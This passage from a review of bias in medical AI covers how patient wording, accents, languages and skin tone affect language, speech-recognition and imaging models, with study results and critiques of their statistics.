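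Llama 3's answers differed between Black and white users on just under half of the questions, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Both models were slightly more likely to recommend care to most non-white groups than to white users, and less likely to recommend it to older people with the same symptoms. The average differences by race and gender were small, at most two or three percentage points on a question where the model was evenly split. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

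It's also unclear which features of the conversations affected the models' responses. Some users may have stated their identity, and many conversations were about values or controversial subjects, so the topic could matter as well as the style. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the study provides little evidence about African American English.

### The same illness in three voices

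Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested whether the way patients describe their illness affects the diagnosis. They took 1,000 US medical exam cases and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice is a doctor's summary. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient talks about money and work, and in the cultural voice, about family and tradition, often in metaphors. None of the prompts allowed demographic labels. A second model call checked each retelling against the original, and any retelling that was missing a fact was redone. Three physicians who read the retellings of 100 cases found no lost or altered facts.

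The researchers gave all 3,000 retellings to 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, including two medical ones. Average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. Across the two patient voices, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower than in the clinical voice (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), which means 26% more wrong answers. Every model did worse with the patient voices, and larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

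In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper with frontotemporal dementia has become irritable, muddles his accounts and can't find words. In the clinical version he denies hallucinations, and eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Only two models got it right, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models gave exactly the same wrong answers to the socioeconomic version, in which he says plainly, "I ain't seeing things."

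The voices differ in more than style. The patient versions are over twice as long, use the first person and often add details such as a home remedy. Gemini wrote them at a higher temperature (0.90, compared with 0.25), which makes its wording more varied. Length doesn't seem to matter, since the loss in accuracy was about the same for shorter and longer retellings. In 84 socioeconomic retellings, Gemini pasted the whole original case at the end, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice. Missing facts can't explain that loss, though the added details might. A neutral retelling at the same length and temperature would have isolated the effect of voice, but the researchers did not include one.

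They tried several remedies. The table gives averages for the 11 models that could carry them all out, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 points |
| Ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Reason step by step and ignore style | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
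| Extract the facts into fixed fields, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |
| Rewrite as a doctor's summary, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |

Extracting facts into fields halved the gap by making the answers worse for everyone. Singh and colleagues favour rewriting, which also halved the gap but improved accuracy for the patient voices. However, step-by-step reasoning alone gave the same accuracy for those voices (58.6%).

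Rewriting also introduces errors. About a third of the rewrites of patient voices included a numerical age that the patient hadn't given, typically eight years off. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the patient's account. If such a rewrite replaced the patient's message in the record, a doctor couldn't tell that these details were invented.

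These results cover models small enough for a hospital to run itself, not the strongest commercial ones. A language model also wrote the patients' voices, so they may not match how real patients talk. The physicians rated the cultural voice the least realistic. In that voice, a shopkeeper tells a doctor that words hide from their tongue "like shy birds in a thicket". The study shows that how someone tells a story affects these models, but it doesn't measure how much less accurate they are for any real community.

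### Typos, tone and gender

Smaller changes can affect advice too. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited cancer patients' messages and health questions from Reddit in nine ways, then asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, made the edits to gender and tone, while simple computer rules added typos and extra spaces and changed capitalization. The paper's figures are changes above the noise floor.

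| Edit | Extra changes in advice on managing at home | Extra cases of wrongly advising it |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 points | 5.1 points |
| Typos | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| All capitals | 5.4 points | 2.9 points |

Colourful language had the largest effect, but this may be partly because the model that made the messages more dramatic also changed how severe the symptoms sounded. Extra spaces can't change how severe symptoms sound, so those results are clearer evidence that the models react to changes that shouldn't matter. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

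In another test, the researchers removed all mentions of gender and had each model infer the patient's gender. Advice still differed between patients a model classified as women and those it classified as men, so removing gendered words from a message doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

The typos were meant to represent patients with limited English or little computer experience. Random misspellings imitate second-language writers poorly, because these writers are more likely to choose an unusual word or translate an idiom literally.

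*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, added a comparison with ten physicians. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in colourful language cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. Because rewriting might have changed a case's clinical meaning, the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of rewrite, accuracy on these cases fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma 27B, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B. Selecting cases this way guarantees that the physicians appear consistent, but the models' losses are still hard to justify.

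The two studies found harm in opposite directions. In the first, rewording tended to reduce the care that models recommended. In the second, most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and rewording often increased it further. The models, cases and editing methods all differed, so we can't assume that an emotional message will always lead models to recommend too little care, or too much.

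### From voice to medical record

Many patients speak to a clinic instead of writing, and software may convert their speech to text before a language model processes it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes this process in ambient scribes, which are tools that listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. A microphone records the sound as a digital signal. Speech recognition software then identifies the most probable words, and further processing may label who said what. A language model turns this transcript into a draft note. In other systems, the model might answer the patient directly.

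A mistake at any step affects the ones after it. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) gives "diuretics" for "Dioralyte" as an example of a transcription error. Dioralyte is a British brand of rehydration salts, while diuretics make the body lose water. Suppose a man with diarrhoea says he's been taking Dioralyte and feels dizzy. If the word is transcribed as "diuretics", the note lists a diuretic among his medicines, and a model using the note attributes his dizziness to a drug he has never taken. The model's reasoning could be sound, and a text benchmark would never reveal the problem because its cases start with the correct word.

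Mistakes about who is speaking can be just as serious. If the software attributes the doctor's question "any chest pain?" to the patient, the note may record a symptom the patient doesn't have. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) tested eight systems that separate speakers and found them less accurate on medical conversations than on general ones. Training one of them on African-accented speech halved its errors overall, but medical conversations remained harder.

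### What word error rate misses

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words replaced by a wrong one, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number of words actually spoken. It can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

Word error rate counts every word equally. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who says "there is some extra bleeding", which the software transcribes as "there isn't some extra bleeding". One of five words is wrong, so the error rate is 20%. If the software had written "there's some extra bleeding", one word would be replaced and one left out, for an error rate of 40% with no change in meaning. In a 1,000-word visit, the dangerous change from "is" to "isn't" would add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

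Ellis and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' remarks from mock GP visits and real calls after cataract surgery. Most of the errors did not change the clinicians' understanding of the patient, and word error rate poorly predicted which ones did. Measures designed to compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the clinicians' agreed verdict on 45 of 50 test cases. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the cataract calls, and the study covered only English and did not compare accents.

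Another option is to count errors only in medical terms. Adedeji and colleagues did this for mock consultations from three countries:

| Recordings | Error rate, all words | Error rate, medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| United Kingdom | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Nigeria | 17.2% | 23.8% |

The error rate for the Nigerian recordings was about twice the American rate overall, but more than five times the American rate for medical terms. The overall rate therefore leaves out much of the difference that matters for care. Accent may not be the only cause, because the three sets also covered different illnesses and came from different recordings.

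The researchers also had language models correct the transcripts, though a fluent correction can replace a word that was right. The corrections helped the weaker speech systems but raised the error rate of one of the best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 10.2% to 12.9% on the Nigerian recordings.

### Accents, languages and speech impairments

High scores on standard tests don't carry over to accented medical speech. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 2.0% on audiobooks and 31.8% on mock Nigerian consultations. Some of that gap comes from the type of speech, since Whisper's error rate was 16.0% on recordings of ordinary meetings. The best system on the consultations, which the researchers' own company sells, had an error rate of 18.1%. Its lead still suggests that training on African speech helps.

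A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* describes a study by Zolnoori and colleagues (2024) of American patients talking to nurses in home care. With Amazon's general transcription service, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, a difference that a test could not detect by changing the race label in a written case.

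*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight speech recognition systems on 162 real psychiatric interviews in India, recorded on phones in busy wards and clinics. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 14.2% of words wrong in English, 18.5% in Hindi and 35.0% in Kannada, a major language of southern India. Whisper's error rate in Kannada was 98.6%, mostly because it left words out.

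Kumar and colleagues also compared groups of speakers and found that a system from the Indian company Sarvam had a median error rate of 56.8% for patients and 50.5% for doctors. Patients often speak in short or broken sentences, and the microphone may pick them up less clearly, so the software makes more errors with the person describing the symptoms.

The error rate was higher for patients without a degree than for graduates (43.2% and 37.6%), but language explains part of that gap. Graduates made up about two thirds of the English interviews and only a fifth of the Kannada ones. In the English interviews, the rate was slightly lower for patients without a degree (31.9% and 32.8%). The gap remained in Kannada, at 5.4 points, but only about ten of those interviews were with graduates. Pooling all three languages in an audit could make a language gap look like an education gap.

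Illness can also make speech harder to recognise. A stroke or Parkinson's disease can cause dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech due to poor muscle control. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, general-purpose systems need special adaptation to work reliably for these speakers. A clinic that treats many stroke patients should measure error rates for them separately, because a good overall average could hide very poor results for this group.

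### Tools that write visit notes

Information can also go missing when a visit relies on an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five visits with an English-speaking clinician, a Spanish-speaking patient and an interpreter who made 20 scripted mistakes, ten in interpreting each speaker. They tested two commercial scribes. One repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes, eight in interpreting the patient and three in interpreting the clinician. The other repeated 12, including all ten in interpreting the patient.

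In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter left out the black stools, the patient answered no, and both scribes' notes said the patient denied having either. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would probably have written the same thing, so the study doesn't show that scribes are worse than doctors. In another scene, one scribe recorded a child's wheezing from the original Spanish even though the interpreter had left it out. Software that understands both languages could catch some interpreting mistakes, but these two scribes did so unreliably.

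In ordinary practice, doctors are supposed to correct the draft. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) observed 535 visits to 12 Dutch GPs, with a scribe used in about half the visits. The scribe saved 43 seconds of documentation per visit, but the GPs had to check and adjust nearly every summary. They said the summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages or when more people were in the room. Interviews showed no difference in comfort with the tool by age, ethnic background or education, but the researchers didn't measure whether the notes were less accurate for some groups.

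*Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations of scribes have involved mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. The studies described here show how errors arise and who is more exposed to them, but none measured whether a faulty transcript, or advice that changed with a patient's wording, led to worse health.

The risk is probably greater where no clinician reads the transcript. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developers' account of an automated phone assistant for patients, describes software mishearing the Spanish *sí* ("yes") as the English letter "C". If the assistant had just asked whether the patient was still taking a blood thinner, the answer could be lost, and only the patient could notice.

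## Bias in the reading of medical images

Testers can't change the patient described in a chest X-ray by swapping a word, as they can in text. An image generator could redraw the scan as if it belonged to another patient, but it might also alter the shadow that shows the disease or repeat a bias from its own training images.

Most studies run a model on scans of real patients and compare its error rates between groups. But the groups differ in more than sex or race. If a model misses more pneumonia in Black patients than in white patients, the cause may be milder disease, older scanners at one hospital or errors in the radiologists' reports that the study treats as correct.

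Many datasets don't allow even this comparison. In *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) catalogued medical image collections with at least 10,000 images and found none from Africa. Two large American chest X-ray collections record age, sex and race, while those from Spain and Brazil record only age and sex.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

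Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned to read chest X-rays from radiologists' reports. CheXzero converts X-rays and sentences into lists of numbers of the same length, and it was trained to give each X-ray and its report similar lists. To check for pneumonia, it compares the X-ray's list with the lists for "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the closer match determines the score. Nobody has to label the training images by disease, so in theory the model is less likely to pick up labellers' biases.

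The researchers used five public datasets:

| Dataset | Place | Images | Race recorded | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | Yes | Software that reads the reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,458 | Yes | Radiologists, for 666 test images |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | No | Software that reads the reports |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | No | Physicians, for 39,053 images |
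| VinDr | Hanoi | 5,323 | No | Radiologists |

On the 666 CheXpert test images, CheXzero roughly matched or outperformed three board-certified radiologists at detecting fluid around the lungs, cloudy areas in the lungs and a widened outline of the heart and central chest. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race, and between white men and Black women, than the radiologists' averaged results did.

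The published p-values greatly overstate how certain that comparison is. The smallest, about 10⁻²⁰⁶, apparently reflects the 1,000 resampled versions of the data that the researchers generated, not the number of patients. About 5% of CheXpert patients are Black, so if the test images have the same mix, only about 36 of them show a Black patient. Averaging the three radiologists' readings could also cancel out opposite biases among them.

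MIMIC has far more images, including 55,611 of Black patients. On these images, CheXzero classified sick patients as healthy more often when they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and more often still for some combinations, such as Black women. Among women, the rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. A second vision-language model gave similar results.

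The researchers could check many more findings in PadChest. They kept 48 that appeared in more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected reasonably well. For 31 of these, the miss rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules.

Chance probably accounts for some of those 31 gaps. If a finding appeared in 100 images, half of them of women, and the model missed 30% of cases in both sexes, a gap of more than five points would still appear more than half the time. Multiple nodules appeared in only 102 images, so the true gap could easily be 15 points larger or smaller, although the published interval is only 22.5% to 26.0%. The count of 31 also doesn't show which sex had the higher miss rate.

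Gaps between age groups were larger, exceeding 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings. For tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck), the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was 100 points. The model must have found every tube in one group and none in the other, which can easily happen when one group is very small. Only about 9% of PadChest images show patients aged 18 to 40.

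A newer model had much smaller accuracy gaps between patient groups. In *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their model, BiasCareVL, with three radiologists on 26 chest X-ray categories. The model's average accuracy ranged from 84.9% to 86.1% across Asian, Black and white patients, a spread of 1.2 points, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 points for the radiologists. Across age groups, the spread was 5.7 points for the model and 11.8 to 14.4 for the radiologists.

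These figures don't directly contradict the CheXzero results, because they measure average accuracy, which can hide unequal miss rates. Some of the 26 categories were also very rare in the test set. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume every model is less fair than the radiologists it might assist.

### Recovering race from an X-ray

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a patient's sex, age and race can be predicted from CheXzero's internal numbers. They took 480 MIMIC images with equal numbers from each sex, age and race group. Without changing CheXzero, they trained a simple classifier to predict these traits from the numbers the model produces just before its final output.

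The classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, meaning that in 78% of pairs of one Black patient and one patient of another race, it gave the Black patient the higher "Black" score. This is different from naming the correct race for 78% of patients. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC was 0.92 for women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.83 for Black women.

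Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience tried to guess the same traits from the same images. They did fairly well on sex, worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favoured the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. But the result shows that a computer can detect race from an X-ray when an experienced doctor sees no sign of it.

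Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that deep learning models can recognise a patient's race in medical images. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues used 127,118 CheXpert images to study a Google foundation model, which is trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to their own tasks. Google had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India.

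Glocker and colleagues looked for the directions in which the model's internal numbers varied most. The first three mainly separated sick patients from healthy ones. The researchers made 12 comparisons between the sexes and between pairs of racial groups along these three directions, and ten showed significant differences. Four of the 12 showed significant differences in an ordinary model trained first on everyday photographs and then on CheXpert.

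The researchers then trained disease detectors on top of the Google model. Measured by detection rate minus false alarm rate, the detectors scored 10.7% to 11.6% below their own average when looking for fluid around the lungs in Black patients. For women, they scored 6.8% to 7.8% below average on the label "no finding". The ordinary model had smaller gaps and performed better overall. That may be partly because the researchers could adjust all of it to CheXpert, while Google didn't allow outsiders to change the inside of its model.

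### Why recovering race doesn't prove that a model uses it

Information can be present in a model without affecting its diagnosis. Imagine a model that keeps two numbers for each X-ray, *h* for how hazy the lungs look and *r* for some feature that differs by race. It calculates

disease score = *a* × *h* + *b* × *r*.

A model that reads chest images may encode a patient's race without using it to score disease. A separate classifier could then still recover race from the model's features, but two patients with equally hazy lungs would get the same disease score. If the score does depend on the encoded race, the two patients' scores could differ because of race. A high AUC for predicting race shows only that the model encodes race, not whether the disease score depends on it.

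The results for the Google model come closer to showing that it used sex and race, because these varied along the same directions as disease. The researchers also resampled the test images so that groups matched in age and in how common each disease was, but they couldn't match everything. If the Black patients had smaller amounts of fluid around their lungs, a detector that didn't use race would still miss it more often in them.

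A more direct test would remove the race information from the model's internal numbers and check whether the diagnoses change. Yang and colleagues took an easier approach and added the patient's group to the text, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for cloudy lungs and for "no finding", but not for pneumonia. So mentioning a patient's group in the text can affect CheXzero's diagnoses, but it is still unclear whether the traces of race in the image also affect them.

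### Cut-offs and base rates

A single cut-off can produce unequal miss rates even if the AUC is the same in every group. Suppose that in group A, healthy patients' scores average 0 and sick patients' scores average 2, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, everyone scores half a point lower. If the clinic flags anyone who scores above 1, it misses about 16% of sick patients in group A and 31% in group B.

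| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 16% | 31% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 16% | 7% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Group B has almost twice as many missed cases as group A and fewer than half as many false alarms. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.5 would make both rates match group A's. CheXzero's errors followed a similar pattern on MIMIC, where groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. This suggests that part of the gap comes from shifted scores rather than a poorer ability to recognise disease.

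Base rates (how common a disease is in each group) can cause such a shift. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease after the X-ray = odds before the X-ray × strength of the evidence,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the image is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. If 40% of older patients have a disease, their odds before the X-ray are 2 to 3. If 10% of younger patients have it, theirs are 1 to 9. To reach a 50% probability, the evidence needs a strength of 1.5 for an older patient and 9 for a younger one. A model that can tell age from an X-ray and estimates probabilities correctly would therefore miss more sick young people at the same cut-off.

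Yang and colleagues found that disease rates differed between groups in MIMIC. They chose the cut-off that gave the greatest difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate across all patients. This treats a one-point rise in missed disease as no worse than a one-point rise in false alarms. That is a strange choice for a screening tool, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. The choice also affects the comparison with radiologists, who set their own cut-offs, because a radiologist who rarely misses disease is unlikely to show a large gap in missed disease between groups.

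The remedy for a performance gap between patient groups depends on its cause. A model whose scores are shifted for one group needs a different cut-off, while a model that can't recognise the disease in some patients needs better training.

The gaps also varied by hospital. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC than a conventional model trained on disease labels, although the two had nearly the same AUC for "no finding" (0.85 and 0.84). On the other four datasets, the conventional model generally had smaller gaps, so a hospital can't rely on a fairness result from elsewhere, even for the same model.

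### Skin tone

Photographs of skin show the trait that testers want to compare, skin colour. Most studies sort patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from skin that always burns in the sun and never tans (type I) to skin that almost never burns (type VI). Dermatologists designed the scale to describe sensitivity to ultraviolet light, but AI researchers use it as a measure of skin colour and sometimes as a substitute for race. It matches instrument readings of colour poorly, and people often assign types inconsistently from photographs or records.

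One system studied this way is SkinGPT-4, a chat system for skin photographs. Its developers trained it on 52,929 images and doctors' notes, according to *Pre-trained multimodal large language model enhances dermatological diagnosis using SkinGPT-4*. Nijjer, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases*, had dermatologists rate its answers on 300 cases of six skin diseases. The answers were worse for the darkest skin than for the lightest, by 0.10 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.15 for usefulness to patients. About 18% of the answers contained invented details about objects or body parts in the picture.

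Those gaps are weak evidence by themselves. Only 5.7% of the images in the full dataset, SCIN, show type VI skin. If the 300 cases had the same mix, about 17 would be type VI. Even with 50 cases of each type, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy. The researchers define demographic parity as the difference in correct diagnoses, but the term usually refers to how often a model flags each group.

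*SkinGPT-R1*, a later system from a partly overlapping team, estimates the patient's skin tone from the photograph and uses that estimate to help choose which of its eight small networks, called experts, process the image. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, tested it on 3,333 photographs of ten common skin conditions. SkinGPT-R1 got 55.0% right for type V skin and 54.9% for type VI, compared with 30.9% and 28.1% for Google's MedGemma 1.5.

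That is a large improvement for patients with dark skin, but SkinGPT-R1 still has a gap between skin types. Its accuracy is now lowest for type I, the lightest skin, at 41.4%. The skin-tone experts may not account for all of the improvement, because SkinGPT-R1's training set included 8,220 images from a collection devoted to disease in Black skin, while MedGemma is a general medical model. But when the developers removed the experts, accuracy fell most on types V and VI, which suggests that the experts do help.

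Shen and colleagues also used Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. It contains 208 images of skin types I and II, 241 of types III and IV, and 207 of types V and VI. SkinGPT-R1's accuracy in its worst group was 7.1%, compared with 1.4% for an older medical model, LLaVA-Med. The developers describe this as a fivefold improvement, which amounts to roughly 15 correct answers instead of three in a group of about 200 images.

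### Changing the skin-type label

A tester can keep a patient's photograph the same and change only the skin type stated in the prompt. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) did this with 656 photographs in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the three most likely diagnoses, first with no skin type in the prompt, then with the correct type, then with each of the two wrong ones. A correct diagnosis earned three points if it was ranked first, two if second and one if third.

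No skin-type label, not even the correct one, significantly changed overall accuracy. The most misleading labels, such as type V–VI on a photograph of type I–II skin, may have done some harm. Among 97 cancers, ChatGPT left the right diagnosis out of its top three in 55 cases without a label and in 63 with the most misleading one (p = 0.043). Gemini's count rose from 42 to 43.

The ChatGPT result needs repeating because each prompt ran only once, so some of the changes may be noise. Gemini's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 11 of the 97 cancers, but the total number correct barely changed. A wrong label also contradicts the photograph, and that contradiction could itself change a model's answers. In the French triage records, a mismatch between the text and the patient's recorded sex changed the model's predictions.

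The gaps between real skin types were much larger than any effect of the label. These are the average scores for cancers when the prompt gave no skin type:

| Model | Types I–II (49 cancers) | Types III–IV (74 cancers) | Types V–VI (48 cancers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Gemini performed better than ChatGPT overall but had a wider gap between skin types. A test that only compared different labels on the same photograph would have missed both gaps. ChatGPT's answers on benign lesions did not follow the pattern, averaging 1.02 for skin types V–VI and 0.78 for types I–II.

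The cause of the gap is less clear. The cancers in the darker-skinned group may have been rarer kinds that are hard to identify on any skin, but Bhagwat and colleagues didn't work out which diagnoses produced it. Their scoring could also have widened the gap, because they accepted any subtype of the common skin cancers as correct but required a closer match for unusual ones.

A model may also score low because it named a different cancer, rather than because it called the cancer harmless, and that answer could still lead to a biopsy. Gemini listed at least one cancer for 81% of the malignant lesions, but it did the same for 77% of the benign ones, so a patient would learn little from such a warning.

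### A null result for sex and age

Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sex and Age Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found no significant sex or age bias in ChatGPT-4. They gave the model 972 images taken with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin, and asked it to choose between melanoma, an ordinary mole and a benign keratosis, which is a harmless growth. It was right for 46.5% of women and 49.7% of men.

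With 411 images of women and 561 of men, the study could have missed a true gap between the sexes of up to about ten points. ChatGPT-4 was right only 48% of the time overall, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers also tested a model that guessed at random, and it too passed as unbiased. Equal error rates don't help patients much unless the model is also reasonably accurate.

The same study reports that another model, LLaVA-1.6, was biased against women when identifying moles (p = 0.005). Its accuracy was 50.3% for women and 58.8% for men, a gap of 8.5 points. But ChatGPT-4 had the same gap on the same moles (43.4% and 51.9%), with a reported p-value of 0.141. A standard chi-square test on the published accuracies gives p ≈ 0.14 for both models. The lower p-value reported for LLaVA-1.6 may come from how the researchers handled the 70 moles for which it gave no usable answer. Either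 way, the evidence of sex bias is about equally weak for the two models.

### Tests across more models and image types

Two benchmarks from 2024 allow broader comparisons. One of them, *FMBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested eight open vision-language models on 10,000 photographs of the back of the eye from one Boston hospital. A language model wrote 30,000 questions based on the doctors' notes, and the tested models answered in free text, which is closer to how people use such models than producing a disease score.

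The gaps between groups in question answering were mostly small and didn't always favour the same groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, averaged 0.36 for Asian and Black patients and 0.33 for white patients, and 0.35 for men and 0.33 for women. Some questions concerned tests or treatment, which the photograph may not show, and the scoring tool was built for radiology reports. When the models had to write a full report, their scores were too close to zero for a useful comparison between groups.

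*FMBench* also groups patients by their recorded language, but it asks all its questions in English, so it doesn't test for a gap between languages. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.29 for English speakers, 0.36 for Spanish speakers and 0.16 for speakers of other languages. A patient's language doesn't affect their retina, so these differences probably come from small groups, different eye diseases or differences in the notes. Gaps this large can therefore appear without any bias in how the model treats a group.

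Wu and colleagues combine performance and fairness in a single score,

FAP = average score − λ × spread between groups,

where λ sets how much unfairness counts. Both the average and the spread give each group a weight that depends on its size, so a small group barely affects the result. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 45% lower for speakers of other languages than for English speakers, yet its spread by language was only 4.5% of its average score. A measure meant to reveal unfairness can therefore hide it when the group affected is a small minority. Reporting the worst group's score alongside it would help.

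*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was a much broader study, with 20 foundation models and 17 datasets of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, and eye and skin images. Some models classified disease, while others did segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour. A model that outlines tumours less accurately in women could mislead a surgeon even if it detects every tumour.

The researchers found bias in most settings, and its size depended on both the model and how they used it. Within a dataset, however, the gaps between groups were consistent across models. If models with different designs and training all do worse on the same group, the cause is probably in the images, the labels or the patients' diseases, so switching models may do little to help.

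### Reducing the gaps

Developers can try to reduce bias by showing a model more images from small groups, penalising unequal errors during training or discouraging it from encoding sex and race. Jin and colleagues found that existing methods had limited effect on foundation models that had been adapted by changing only a small part of each one.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and puts solved examples in the prompt. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B on detecting glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in eye images. The method gives the model eight examples that resemble the new case, balanced between sick and healthy patients and between groups such as men and women.

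| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap by gender | Gap by race | Gap by ethnicity | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 5.1 points | 11.3 points | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Eight chosen at random | 65.0% | 4.1 points | 5.6 points | 8.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Eight balanced examples | 66.4% | 3.7 points | 7.1 points | 6.4 points | 5.8 points |

Balanced examples cut the average gap by about four points, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. With 1,000 test images, that rise could be chance, but there is no sign that narrowing the gap reduced accuracy.

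Most of the benefit came from having any examples. Eight random ones did nearly as well as the balanced method on the average gap and better on the gap by race. The choice between the two methods probably matters less than the table suggests, since another table in the same paper gives the balanced method an accuracy of 65.3% and a racial gap of 4.2 points. A clinic with a few hundred labelled images could try random examples and measure the gaps among its own patients before doing anything more elaborate.

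## Images and text together, in English and other languages

A radiologist's written description of a scan contains much of the information in the scan, so testers can give a model either one and see whether the gaps between patient groups change. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues did this with 286 cases from a long-running quiz in the journal *Radiology* (*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, 2026).

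Each case comes with a short medical history, the images, a description of what they show and the correct diagnosis. The researchers started with 330 cases and dropped 44 involving diseases that are much more common in one sex, such as breast diseases. They then added one of eight labels to the start of every history, such as "A 45-year-old Black female", and left the rest of the history unchanged. The labels covered men and women who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white.

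GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed each version from the history and the written findings, and separately from the history and the images. Of the three prompts, the basic one asked for the most probable diagnosis, the "self-consistency" one told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and the "chain-of-thought" one told it to think step by step. Three runs of each combination produced 286 × 8 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 123,552 responses. A diagnosis counted as correct if at least two of three radiologists accepted it.

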